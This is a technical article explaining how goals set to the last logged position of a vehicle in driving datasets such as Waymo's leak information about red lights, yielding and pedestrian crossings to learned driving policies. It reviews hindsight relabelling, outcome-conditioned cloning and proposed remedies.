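# Driving goals taken from logged expert trajectories: how they leak stopping and yielding, and what to use instead

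## Driving logs, driving policies and the goals they are given

A driving policy is a function that maps what a vehicle observes (the road, other road users, its own speed) to its next action, usually a steering angle and an acceleration. Engineers can write this function by hand, but many researchers now train it as a neural network, either on recordings of real traffic or in simulators that draw their scenes from those recordings. The policy also needs a goal, because its observations don't determine which way to turn at a junction. Designers often use the recorded driver's last position as the goal the policy has to reach. That position depends on where the driver wanted to go, but also on red lights and other traffic, so the goal can reveal that the driver stopped or yielded.

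### What a log contains

A log is a recording of real traffic that contains positions over time, a road map and, in some datasets, the states of the traffic lights. Much of the research relies on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which the self-driving car company released in 2021. To build it, Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues searched a far larger stock of driving for interactions such as merges and unprotected turns (*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, 2021). They kept about 104,000 stretches of 20 seconds from six American cities, a total of 574 hours, and cut them into scenes of 9.1 seconds. Each scene has 91 steps at ten samples a second, with 10 steps of history, one for the present and 80 of future (Waymo, *Motion*). This split suits the dataset's original purpose of forecasting, in which a model sees about one second of traffic and has to predict the next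 eight.

For each step, the log holds the position, size, heading and velocity of every car, cyclist and pedestrian that the recording car could track. The map covers lane centres, lane boundaries, road edges, crosswalks, speed bumps and stop signs. The data also include the state of each observed traffic light and the lanes it controls. More than 32 road users appear in 46% of the scenes.

The recordings are also incomplete, because each comes from one car's sensors and lacks anything hidden from that car. Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues (2022), in *Nocturne*, a driving simulator that loads these scenes, warn that vehicles appear and disappear in the data and that the lights the car could see may not be enough to work out the true state of the signals. For their first benchmark they dropped every scene with traffic lights, which left 134,453 of 487,004 scenes. Waymo improved the time alignment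 of the lights in an October 2024 release, but the colour of the light in front of a car may still be unknown even when the log shows to the tenth of a second when the car stopped.

The driver whose trajectory is used for training is usually called the expert, though the term doesn't imply special skill. Waymo describes its data as an unlabelled mixture of manual and autonomous driving, so the expert may have been Waymo's own software.

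### Copying the expert and learning from reward

The most direct way to use a log is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to reproduce the expert's actions. The developer extracts pairs from the log, each an observation oᵢ and the action aᵢ that the expert took next, and adjusts the parameters θ of the policy π so that the expert's actions become as probable as possible:

minimise over θ: Σᵢ −log π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ)

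*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) uses this form. The loss is small where the policy gives high probability to what the expert did, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. For policies that output a single steering angle instead of probabilities, the loss can be the squared difference between that angle and the expert's. In both cases the expert's behaviour serves as the definition of good driving, so nobody has to write one.

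Reinforcement learning does require a definition. The policy drives in a simulator, and a reward function written by the designer scores what happens. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the quantity to maximise as the expected value of the discounted return,

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. A γ below 1 makes a late reward worth less than an early one. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it comes after 15 steps and 0.84 if it comes after 17. With steps of a tenth of a second, the rate of the Waymo logs, γ = 0.95 corresponds to looking about two seconds ahead. Any reward for arriving is therefore also a reward for arriving early, unless another term in the reward pushes the other way.

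A simulator also has to move the other vehicles. It can replay their logged movements, which do not react to the policy, or have copies of the policy drive them, which is called self-play. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained one small network to control up to 64 road users per scene, each acting on its own view. The reward was 1 for coming within two metres of a goal position, and the penalty was 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. After a day of training on a single graphics processor, the vehicles reached their goals 99.8% of the time in 10,000 scenes not used in training, and collisions and road departures together stayed below 0.8%.

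A policy trained only to reach its destination safely won't necessarily drive like a human. Cornelisse and colleagues (2026) point out that it may learn to get there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road if nothing in the reward forbids it.

### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

There are two ways to test how well a policy drives. Open-loop evaluation replays a recording and measures how close the policy's predictions come to what the expert did. This takes little compute and needs no simulator, but *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) notes, in a critique of one popular benchmark, that the policy's actions never affect what happens next. Closed-loop evaluation lets the policy drive, so its earlier actions, including its mistakes, affect each new scene.

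The two can disagree badly. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, tested six leading driving models on ordinary turns. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a four-second plan from a single logged moment, the four models with a score there produced a successful plan for 86–95% of turns. When the models had to drive the turns themselves, under a more lenient rule, the six passed 36% on average and the best passed 68%. The usual explanation is compounding error: a cloned policy drifts slightly, arrives in a situation that no expert ever got into, and does worse there because its training data hold nothing similar. One model's plans strayed more than a metre from the human path in 2–3% of frames inside a junction when it started from the human driver's positions, and in 12% when it continued from its own. (Running a red light did not count as a failure in these tests, so the figures concern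 steering through a junction and not stopping in front of one.)

How well an open-loop score predicts closed-loop driving depends on what it measures. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for methods tested both ways. Distance from the recorded trajectory had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the closed-loop score, which over seven methods is indistinguishable from no correlation. NAVSIM's score, which checks for collisions, road departures and progress, had a correlation of 0.90 over eight methods. Eight methods is a small sample, but the contrast is a reason not to treat closeness to the expert's path as a measure of driving skill.

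The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that open-loop measures often penalise valid alternatives. If the recorded driver turned right, a faultless left turn counts as an error. The policy could not have known to turn right unless it had some indication of where the driver was heading.

### Why a policy needs a goal

Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017) formalise the problem in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*. Behavioural cloning assumes that the observation o explains the action a, so that a = E(o) for some function E that describes the expert. This is roughly true on an open road. At a junction, the same view permits left, right and straight on, and the choice also depends on the driver's internal state h, which includes the intended destination. The expert's action is then a = E(o, h), which a policy that receives only o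 cannot learn.

The loss determines what the policy learns instead. If half the experts at a fork steer 20 degrees left and the other half steer 20 degrees right, the single angle with the smallest squared error is zero, which points the car straight at whatever divides the two roads. A policy that outputs probabilities can represent the split, but it then has to guess a direction, and it may guess differently at the next step. Dean Pomerleau, who trained an early neural network to steer a vehicle, saw this at forks, where the result was often "an oscillation in the dictated travel direction".

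The remedy is to supply the missing information as an extra input, which turns π(a | o) into π(a | o, g), a goal-conditioned policy. Codevilla and colleagues used commands as the goal. During two hours of simulated driving, the human driver pressed a button before each junction to indicate left, right or straight on. The researchers then tested the trained policies on 50 trips of at least a kilometre in the same town. The policy without commands completed 20% of them, and the best version with commands completed 88%. The form of the goal also matters, since a third policy, given an arrow pointing to the trip's end point instead of a command, completed only 24%. It tended to leave the road trying to cut straight across. The experiment did not test stopping at lights, because the human driver had ignored traffic lights and stop signs throughout.

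In reinforcement learning, the goal also defines success. In the standard set-up Murphy describes, the policy receives a goal g and gets a reward of 1 for reaching it. Without the goal, the self-play reward above would contain only penalties, which a car could avoid by staying parked.

### Why the goal comes from the log

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) reports that most learned planners forecast the car's own motion conditioned on a desired goal location. Every training example therefore needs a goal location. The natural choice would be the driver's destination, the place the driver was heading for regardless of when the recording stopped, but *TrafficBots* (Zhang, Liniger and colleagues, 2023) reports that no motion prediction dataset contains it. Most vehicles in a log were recorded only because they passed a car with sensors, so the people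 collecting the data usually wouldn't know where those drivers were going.

Waymo now provides more route information for the recording car. In 2025 it released a separate dataset for camera-based driving that includes routing instructions as text, and in October 2025 it updated the Motion Dataset with examples of valid routes the car could have taken. Neither source gives routes for the other road users in a scene, but self-play needs a goal for each vehicle the policy controls.

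The last recorded position, by contrast, is already in the log for every tracked vehicle. A goal set to that position is an endpoint goal. Endpoint goals also help avoid unreachable targets, from which a policy learns little. A point picked carelessly from the map might lie behind a barrier or too far away. Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) wanted "valid goals", and they assumed that a simulated vehicle could reach its endpoint within nine seconds because the person in the recording had done so. This assumption doesn't hold for every vehicle. Vinitsky and colleagues found that, because of labelling errors, about 3% of vehicles had trajectories crossing a road edge that the map marks as impassable, and they left those vehicles on replay.

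The main argument for taking goals from logs is convenience, and designers have other options. The simulator behind *TerraTransfer* (2026) uses maps from another driving dataset but none of its trajectories. It samples a reachable goal for each vehicle from the lane network, then samples another when the vehicle arrives.

### One trajectory, two uses

Training can therefore use a logged trajectory in two separate ways, as the behaviour to copy and as the source of the goal. Codevilla's cloned policies copied the logged behaviour, but their commands came from the driver's button. The 2025 self-play policy took every goal from a log without copying any logged behaviour.

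Descriptions of training data can easily blur the distinction between logged actions and logged goals. The 2026 paper by Cornelisse and colleagues combines self-play with a penalty for straying from a cloned policy. With 30 minutes of human driving, this method cut at-fault collisions with replayed human traffic to 0.7%, from 2.1% for a pure self-play policy. The paper lists the pure self-play policy as using no human driving data, which is correct for actions, but the starting positions and goals in every training scene came from the logs for both policies.

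The overlap is even closer when a policy imitates the logged behaviour and also receives the endpoint, because one of its inputs is the last point of the trajectory it has to reproduce. An open-loop test then scores the policy against that same trajectory.

The endpoint of a logged drive can carry information besides where the driver was going. *Nocturne* defines a vehicle's goal as coming within one metre of the expert's final position, one metre per second of the expert's final speed and 0.3 radians of the expert's final heading. If the recording ended while the car was standing still, the goal is to be standing still at that spot, whether the driver had arrived or was waiting for something.

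## How the end of a recording reveals the red light

A vehicle's position at the end of a recording depends on the driver's intention, the traffic lights and the other road users. When a developer uses that position as the goal, the policy receives it from the first step. The policy can therefore start with information about a light or another driver that the recorded driver only got several seconds later.

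### From the light to the policy's input

*Impact of Traffic Lights on Trajectory Forecasting of Human-driven Vehicles* (2019) used about 502,000 observations of 50 cars near one junction in Ann Arbor, Michigan, to train models that predict a driver's acceleration. The models' inputs included the state of the traffic light, which communication devices at the junction supplied.

The distance a car covers is its average speed multiplied by the time left in the recording, so every second of braking or waiting moves the endpoint back along the road.

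Designers often choose to use the endpoint of a recording as the goal. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) uses the last point of each logged trajectory. The simulator *TerraZero* (2026) also uses the final recorded position in scenes that come from logs, after checking that the lanes connect the vehicle to it. This check removes unreachable goals but keeps those just before a stop line, because a car can easily reach them.

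The policy then takes the goal as an input. In the 2026 self-play method of Cornelisse and colleagues, each vehicle receives its goal as two numbers, the distance ahead and the distance to the side. The rest of its input describes the vehicle itself, up to 31 nearby road users and up to 128 pieces of road. None of the 1,124 input numbers gives the state of a traffic light. The cloned policy used as the human reference has the same inputs. So when the recorded driver brakes for a red light on an otherwise empty road, the goal is the only input that could explain the braking.

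### One approach to a junction, three endpoints

Suppose a car is travelling at 12 m/s (43 km/h) towards a junction. The stop line is 45 m ahead and 8 seconds of recording are left, as in a Waymo scene after the first second of history. The driver wants to go straight on to a destination several kilometres away.

If the light stays green, the driver holds the same speed and covers 12 × 8 = 96 m.

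If the light stays red, the driver has to stop within 45 m. Steady braking at 12² / (2 × 45) = 1.6 m/s² stops the car in 7.5 seconds. The car then stands at the line for the last half-second of the recording, so the endpoint is at 45 m.

If the light is red but turns green after 4 seconds, the driver brakes the same way until then. By that point the car has covered 12 × 4 − ½ × 1.6 × 4² = 35.2 m and has slowed to 5.6 m/s. The driver then accelerates at 1.5 m/s² for the remaining 4 seconds and covers another 5.6 × 4 + ½ × 1.5 × 4² = 34.4 m, which puts the endpoint at 69.6 m.

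| Light | Driver's motion | Endpoint | Final speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green throughout | Holds 12 m/s | 96 m | 12 m/s |
| Red throughout | Brakes for 7.5 s, then stands | 45 m | 0 m/s |
| Red, then green after 4 s | Brakes for 4 s, then accelerates | 69.6 m | 11.6 m/s |

The goals in the three drives differ only because of the light. The driver's intention is the same in all three, and a navigation system would have given the same instruction in each.

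A policy that can see the light could have learned part of this difference anyway, because red and green look different from the start. But nothing in the scene would let it distinguish the 45 m drive from the 69.6 m drive during the first 4 seconds, when the light is red and the driver brakes identically in both. Their goals are still almost 25 m apart from the first step, because one of them already reflects a later light change that nobody at the junction could have foreseen.

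A network can easily extract this information because every scene lasts the same time, so the distance to the goal corresponds to an average speed: 12 m/s for the 96 m endpoint, 8.7 m/s for 69.6 m and 5.6 m/s for 45 m. The goals used by Vinitsky and colleagues are even more explicit because they include the final speed.

### What the light adds once the goal is known

Information theory makes it possible to say how much use the light still is to a policy that has the goal. Let A be the expert's action at some moment, L the state of the light, G the goal, and O everything else the policy observes. The entropy H(A | O) is the uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who knows O, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The conditional mutual information

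I(A; L | O, G) = H(A | O, G) − H(A | O, G, L)

is then the amount by which the light reduces the uncertainty about the action for someone who already knows the goal.

In behavioural cloning with the loss −log₂ π(a | o), the lowest average loss any policy can reach is the entropy of the action given the policy's inputs. The conditional mutual information is therefore how much this minimum falls when a policy that already has the goal can also use the light. If it is zero, a policy that ignores the light can fit the recordings as well as one that obeys it.

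Take the moment when the car is 45 m from the line, and suppose at first that the light is equally likely to stay green or to stay red. There are no other cars, so O is the same in both cases. Without the goal, the expert holds speed or brakes with a probability of one half each:

H(A | O) = 1 bit, H(A | O, L) = 0, so I(A; L | O) = 1 bit

The light is worth a full bit, because it settles the question. With the goal, an endpoint at 96 m always goes with holding speed and one at 45 m always goes with braking:

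H(A | O, G) = 0, H(A | O, G, L) = 0, so I(A; L | O, G) = 0

The goal has made the light worthless for predicting the expert.

Now suppose that half of the red lights turn green after 4 seconds. The endpoints at 96, 45 and 69.6 m have probabilities of ½, ¼ and ¼, so the goal's entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. The light's present colour accounts for one bit. The other half bit is information about whether a red light is about to change, which cannot be observed at that moment.

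The light still tells a policy with the goal nothing more about whether to brake, since both of the shorter endpoints go with braking. The same is true 4 seconds later, when the light changes. A driver would look at the light to decide whether to keep braking, but the policy can tell from the goal, which is now either 9.8 m ahead if the right action is to brake or 34.4 m ahead if it is to accelerate.

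A value of zero means that the recordings don't favour either input, so it doesn't prove that the policy will ignore the light. A policy that relies on the light and one that relies on the goal could have the same loss. Which one training produces depends on which input is easier to learn from, and the goal has some advantages. It is a couple of numbers, present in every training example. Light states are attached to particular lanes, so the network has to work out which one applies, and the state may be missing in the Waymo logs.

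Whichever input the network learns first weakens the training signal for the other. With two possible actions, the gradient of the loss at the network's output is proportional to 1 − p for each example, where p is the probability the network already assigns to the correct action. Once a policy can predict braking from the goal with 99% confidence, the training signal for learning it from the light is one-fiftieth of what it was at p = 0.5.

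*Grounding Spatial Relations in a Compact World Model* (2026) reports a similar shortcut outside driving, in a small network that predicts how a scene will change and also receives a written instruction. When the instruction named the spatial relation the network was supposed to perceive, the network relied on the instruction, even though the scene contained enough information. Weakening another input, the action, even to zero, never made the problem worse. The shortcut depended on whether the instruction named the answer. If driving policies behave similarly, a clearer view of the light may not stop them from relying on a goal that still contains the answer, but this is only an analogy.

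In real traffic, the colour of the light will usually still help to predict the expert's driving, because the endpoint determines the average speed but not when the driver brakes and accelerates. An endpoint at 70 m fits a light that is red now, but it also fits a green light and a lorry that pulls out in 3 seconds. The colour of the light then helps to predict what the expert does first. *Efficient Virtuoso* (2025), a model that plans trajectories towards a given goal, could not settle on the expert's plan without a goal. With the endpoint alone, it could produce a tight cluster of trajectories towards the right place, but these often departed from the expert's path. Adding intermediate points brought them closer. This comparison mostly concerns the shape of the path, so it doesn't measure how much the light still helps prediction. It does support the weaker claim that an endpoint removes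 much, but not all, of the uncertainty about a drive.

### Giving way, and a pedestrian in the middle of the road

The endpoint can also reveal yielding at a junction without a traffic light. Suppose the signal in the example is replaced by a give-way line and another car approaches from the side. If the recorded driver reached the junction well ahead of the other car and went first, the endpoint is at 96 m. If the driver braked for 4 seconds to let the other car pass and then accelerated, the endpoint is at 69.6 m. A policy given the 69.6 m goal at the start can use it to predict that the other driver will go first.

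A goal that reveals which of two cars goes first is in one respect a worse leak than one that reveals a light's present colour, because the policy could have seen the light. At the start of an encounter between two cars, the order is often not yet settled and depends on what both drivers do next. If both orders are equally likely given everything visible, the goal adds one bit of information that no observation could supply. A cloned policy with endpoint goals can then predict the recorded driver better than any policy that has to watch the other car and wait, but it loses this advantage when it has to drive without such goals.

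When one policy controls both cars and both goals come from the same recording, the goals together also show which car goes first. The driver who waited has a nearer goal, for the time available, than the driver who went first. The order is in effect settled before either car moves, so the policy gets less practice at working it out through speed and position, as human drivers do.

Leaving out traffic lights doesn't remove this form of the leak. Vinitsky and colleagues dropped every recording with a light, which left mostly roundabouts, junctions without signals, main roads and car parks. In many of these scenes, drivers have to give way. Under the benchmark's rules, a policy under test may use only information that the vehicle can directly observe, which excludes other vehicles' goals, for example. Yet the standard input includes the vehicle's own goal, which comes from the end of the same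 encounter.

*CaFe* (2026) measured a related leak in traffic simulation, where a model moves all the vehicles and some of them receive written instructions. In one variant, each instruction went only to the vehicle it was for, but vehicles had access to one another's private future plans. Instructions still altered the behaviour of 26.7% of nearby vehicles that had received none. In further tests, the neighbours moved differently even when the instructed vehicle's visible motion was exactly the same, so they were responding to something they could not have seen. The paper's method lets vehicles react only to motion that has already happened. This brought the share to 0.0% and left the realism of the traffic unchanged, at 0.7631 against 0.7628 on a standard score. The leaked information passed between vehicles rather than coming from the end of a recording, but the result suggests that simulated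 traffic can look realistic without this sort of foreknowledge.

Recordings also end while people are crossing the road. Suppose a pedestrian waits at the kerb for a gap in the traffic, steps out 4 seconds before the recording ends and walks at 1.4 m/s. The endpoint is 5.6 m into the road. The pedestrian doesn't intend to stay there, as Zhang and colleagues point out in a similar example, but the endpoint precisely reflects how long the pedestrian waited. If the gap had come 2 seconds later, the endpoint would have been only 2.8 m into the road. A policy that controls this pedestrian and receives the endpoint therefore has information about when the gap will come.

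In use, the same policy would presumably receive a goal on the far pavement. In the recordings, such goals belong to people who had enough time to finish crossing, usually because they set off early. The policy could therefore treat a goal on the far side as a cue to step out at once. This matters for the 2026 method of Cornelisse and colleagues, in which one policy controls pedestrians and cyclists as well as cars. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for driving policies, replays the recorded movements of pedestrians and cyclists, so the problem can't arise for them there.

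### What happens when the goal comes from a navigator

When a goal is taken from the end of a recording, it can substitute for a traffic light. The simulation of Distelzweig and colleagues doesn't include traffic lights or stop signs, and they write that they mitigate this by removing vehicles from the scene once they reach their goals. In the example, a car whose driver stopped at a red light would drive up to the line and be removed there, so it would never cross on red. A policy on the road has no such protection, because its goals come from a navigator, a module that has the route but no information about how long the next light will stay red.

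A policy that has learned to rely entirely on the goal will run the red light if it is given a goal 96 m ahead. In training, the expert always held speed when the goal was this far away, so the policy keeps driving at 12 m/s and crosses the stop line after 3.75 seconds.

A somewhat nearer goal doesn't solve the problem. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) generate waypoints from a lane map, on average 5 seconds apart at the speed limit. At a limit of 12 m/s this is 60 m, whether the light is red or green. Their policies also train with these waypoints, so they avoid the change of goals that a policy trained on the endpoints of recordings would face. In that policy's recordings, a goal 15 m beyond the line came from drivers who braked for a red light and moved off when it changed. Given such a goal, the policy would slow down and then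 drive on at about the usual time, whether or not the light had turned green. An observer who saw only the braking might think the policy was responding to the light.

The opposite error occurs when the navigator places a goal near the stop line and the light is green. In training, a goal at 45 m coincided with braking to a standstill, so the policy brakes at 1.6 m/s² at a green light. If the navigator issues the next goal only when the car arrives, the car has almost stopped by then. This error is less dangerous than running a red light, but drivers behind would not expect it, and the car would lose several seconds at every such junction.

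It is not unusual for a system to take its goals from different sources in training and in use. *DriveZero* (2026), a system from the carmaker Xiaomi, trains with future positions from the log, but in use it takes points along the route, at a distance that grows with the car's speed. It learns from reward and observes the lights, so we can't assume it makes the errors above. For a cloned policy, though, a distance that depends on speed could cause a further problem. If the navigator keeps the goal 8 seconds ahead at the current speed, the goal is 96 m away at 12 m/s and 0 m away at a standstill. In the recordings, a goal at the car's own position means the driver was still waiting when the recording ended. The policy could therefore stay at the line after the light turns green, because its goal would move only if the car did. This would reinforce a habit that driving policies can acquire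 anyway. *MOON* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, describes earlier work in which policies that observed their own speed learned that a stopped car tends to stay stopped. A minimum distance for the goal would avoid this deadlock, but it would also make the goal a signal to go again.

The policy won't necessarily make these errors. In the simple example, the recordings never combine a red light with a goal at 96 m or a green light with a goal at 45 m, so the training loss doesn't constrain what the policy does in those situations. A policy that learned from the light would brake correctly, but its loss on the recordings could be the same as that of a policy that learned from the goal. A test that takes each goal from its own recording will never contain the missing combinations. To find out which policy training has produced, a tester has to create them, for instance by keeping the scene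 fixed and swapping the goals.

### When the endpoint reveals little

How much the goal leaks depends on how much of the endpoint's variation comes from lights and other traffic, and on how precisely the goal records the endpoint.

A longer recording helps if it is long compared with the delay. The nine-second Waymo scenes come from recordings of about 20 seconds, so suppose the goal is taken 19 seconds ahead instead of 8. A driver with a green light then covers 228 m. If the light turns green after 4 seconds and the driver accelerates back to 12 m/s, the endpoint is at about 202 m. A driver who met no light but averaged 10.6 m/s would end up in the same place, so the goal no longer shows whether there was a red light. But the endpoint is at only 105 m if the light stays red for 10 seconds, and still at 45 m if it stays red throughout, so 20 seconds is not long enough. Over five minutes at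 12 m/s, a car covers 3,600 m. The 123 m it loses to a ten-second red light is a little over 3% of that, which ordinary differences in speed would hide.

Coarser goals also reveal less about the light. If the goal gives only the side of the stop line on which the car ended up, a car that ended up before the line must have had a red light. Under the earlier odds, with half of the red lights turning green in time, three quarters of the cars end up beyond the line, and one third of these had a red light at the start. The light's initial color is therefore uncertain by 0.92 bits for those cars and by zero for the others, so seeing the light adds an average of ¾ × 0.92 = 0.69 bits of information. It added none when the goal was the exact endpoint. If the goal were simply the road on the other side of the junction, it would be the same in every case, and seeing the light would add the full bit.

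To hide the light, though, the goal has to be coarser than the difference the light makes to the car's final position. In one comparison, Zhang and colleagues cut the map into pieces of at most 20 points, spaced a metre apart, and used the piece nearest the last recorded position as the goal. The three endpoints in the example are more than 24 m apart, so they would fall on three different pieces and the goal would still reveal the light.

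Endpoints leak little in free-flowing traffic, because cars rarely stop or yield. Cornelisse and colleagues note that in many Waymo scenes the recording car reaches its endpoint without any meaningful interaction. To find difficult cases among 10,000 test scenes, they counted how often the recording car's path crossed other road users' paths and kept the 200 scenes with the most crossings. Some designers exclude cars that barely moved. Vinitsky and colleagues leave a vehicle on replay if it starts within 0.2 m of its goal or never exceeds 0.05 m/s, and Distelzweig and colleagues drop test scenes in which the goal is less than 10 m away. These filters exclude a car that waits at a light for the whole recording, but not one that approaches the light and stops, like the car in the example.

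A small average leak can still do a lot of damage. Suppose the light decides the expert's action in one training moment out of 20, and each of these moments is an even choice between holding speed and braking. Averaged over all the data, even a policy without a goal gains only 0.05 bits of information about the expert's action from the light. If the endpoint reveals the colour in those moments, a policy given that endpoint gains nothing more from the light, and the other 19 moments don't teach it to stop at red.

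## Conditioning on outcomes the driver did not control

An endpoint goal treats the place where a recording ended as the place the driver wanted to reach. Researchers in reinforcement learning make the same substitution on purpose and call it hindsight relabelling. The main condition they have found for doing this safely is that the actions alone decide the outcome, which isn't the case in city traffic.

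### Hindsight relabelling

A robot that earns a reward only for reaching its goal fails almost every early attempt, so it has very little to learn from. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a remedy, which it illustrates with a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net but would have scored if the net had stood further right. The algorithm stores each attempt twice, once with its original goal and once with a goal that the attempt did achieve, so the second copy counts as a success. In one test, the policy had to turn one string of bits into another by flipping one bit at a time. A standard algorithm could manage strings of up to 13 bits, and this relabelling raised the limit to 50. Hindsight relabelling is still the most common form of goal relabelling, according to *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026).

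The swap chooses the new goal after the outcome is known, which Andrychowicz and colleagues do not account for when they justify it. They point out that the goal affects which actions the policy picks but not how the world responds to them, so what an action did under one goal is evidence of what it would do under another. But suppose the puck hits a rut in the ice and goes left or right with equal probability. After relabelling, every shot has its goal on the side where the puck went, so no shot in the data misses, though a player who aimed left would miss half the time. Without the rut, the shot would always go to the same place and relabelling would do no harm.

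Blier and Ollivier (2021) proved in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* that relabelling is unbiased if each action has only one possible result and every goal is reachable from every starting point. Unbiased here means that the true values of the actions are a stable solution of the training. They also proved that relabelling can be biased when results are random, by adding one action to an arbitrary finite environment. The action sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. Relabelling counts each jump as a successful way to reach wherever it led, so training overestimates the action's value for every goal. In their experiments, the policy learned to choose this action every time. For reinforcement learning, *USHER* (2022) reweights the relabelled samples to remove the bias and reports higher success rates in a range of environments with random outcomes.

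A developer who takes endpoint goals from a log relabels under worse conditions than Andrychowicz and colleagues did, because the log contains no original goals. Andrychowicz and colleagues kept the original goals alongside the new ones and continued to run their policy with the original goals as its targets.

### A gamble with numbers

Some methods apply behaviour cloning directly to the relabelled data. The policy receives the outcome of each recorded trajectory as an input and learns to reproduce the actions that preceded it. When the policy is used, the designer gives it a good outcome as the input. The outcome can be a place, as with endpoint goals, or a total reward, as in the Decision Transformer, a popular model for learning from fixed recordings.

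Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, show what goes wrong with a single choice. A risky action pays 10 or −10 with equal probability, so it is worth 0 on average. A safe action pays 6 or 4, so it is worth 5. The recordings come from someone who chose between the two at random. If the designer asks for the highest payoff in the recordings, the probability that the policy gambles is

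P(risky | 10) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 0) = 1

The policy gambles every time and earns 0 on average. The recordings also include losing gambles, but these are labeled −10, so they don't affect what the policy does when the label is 10.

The result also depends on the habits of the people recorded. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a two-armed slot machine. Suppose the good arm pays 90% of the time but the recorded player pulled it in only 10% of rounds, while the bad arm pays 10% of the time and the player pulled it in the other 90%. Wins on the good arm make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of all rounds, and so do wins on the bad arm. A policy conditioned on winning therefore picks each arm half the time and wins 50% of its rounds, when it could win 90% by always picking the good arm.

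More recordings don't change these proportions. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) trained policies on a version of the puzzle game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random. Using all five million steps of data instead of 5% of them made no difference to a policy conditioned on the total reward.

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) similarly conclude in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* that cloning relabelled experience doesn't necessarily improve a policy, though a simple modification guarantees improvement under some assumptions. The general method remains popular, and *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) lists uses ranging from robots to language models trained on their own correct solutions.

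### Three remedies for lucky outcomes

Paster and colleagues prove which goals such a policy can reliably achieve. Let s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁ be the history of states and actions up to some moment, sₜ the next state and z the goal. If the policy reproduces the recorded action frequencies exactly, it reliably achieves z if and only if

P(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁) = P(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, z)

at every step. In words, someone who knows the history must learn nothing more about what the world will do next from being told the goal. The paper names final states, along with total rewards, as common choices of goal that often fail this condition. An endpoint is a final state.

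Their remedy, ESPER, sorts the trajectories into groups. One network assigns the groups so that membership helps to predict the actions. A second network is trained to predict the next state from membership, and the first is penalised when those predictions are accurate. Each trajectory then receives the average reward of its group as its label. In Villaflor's gamble, this would ideally put all the risky choices in a group labelled 0 and all the safe ones in a group labelled 5, so a policy conditioned on 5 would choose the safe action. In the 2048 game, ESPER raised the score from 0.57 to 0.81 out of 1, compared with 0.70 for a strong conventional method. ESPER needs a reasonably good model of how the environment behaves, and its training can be unstable. Paster and colleagues tested it only on rewards, and they caution that an average may suit other kinds of goal less well.

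Yang and colleagues found an error in the first version of the theorem, which had allowed policies without memory. In their counterexample, a policy chooses 0 or 1 at each of two steps. One group contains the sequences 00 and 11, and the other contains 01 and 10. A policy without memory that imitates the first group picks 0 or 1 with equal probability at both steps, so half the time it produces a sequence from the second group. Paster and colleagues accepted the correction, and the theorem now requires a policy that uses the history. They add that policies without memory work well in practice.

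Yang and colleagues also object that two very different behaviours can have the same average reward, and a policy conditioned on that average would mix them. In their own method, a network compresses the future of each trajectory into a summary z, which the policy receives as its input. The summary may contain information about later actions, but it has to satisfy

I(rₜ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0 and I(sₜ₊₁; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0

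where rₜ is the reward and I is the conditional mutual information used earlier for the traffic light. They prove that the reward predicted for a given z then equals the reward the policy actually earns, provided that the recordings match the real environment and the training is perfect. On the slot machine, the method came close to the best possible result at every setting. In a game where a walker slips on ice, it did no better than the alternatives when the recordings came from a fairly good player. It did clearly better when 70% of the recorded player's moves were random.

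Villaflor and colleagues tested their remedy on driving. In the simplest test, a car follows another for ten seconds and earns reward for distance, with a penalty of 100 for a crash. Half the time, the car in front brakes hard at the last possible moment, and the follower can't predict whether it will. A Decision Transformer conditioned on the highest recorded reward crashed every time the leader braked. When conditioned on the average reward of the best recorded driver, it never crashed but missed chances to go faster.

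Their method learns one model of the policy's possible behaviours and a separate one of how traffic might respond. It then picks the behaviour i whose worst outcome over the responses j is best:

maxᵢ minⱼ Rᵢⱼ

where Rᵢⱼ is the predicted reward. This avoided every crash and earned 78.5, against 28.5 for the optimistic Decision Transformer and 78.6 for the best recorded driver. In larger tests in CARLA, a driving simulator, the advantage mostly disappeared. On routes through an unfamiliar town, the method completed 96.3% of trips, plain cloning 95.3% and a conventional method of offline reinforcement learning 99.0%. On a harder set of routes, a Decision Transformer with a hand-tuned target scored slightly higher, 70.4 against 68.5. The toy test is good evidence that optimism can cause crashes. The CARLA results are weaker evidence that a driving policy needs this particular remedy.

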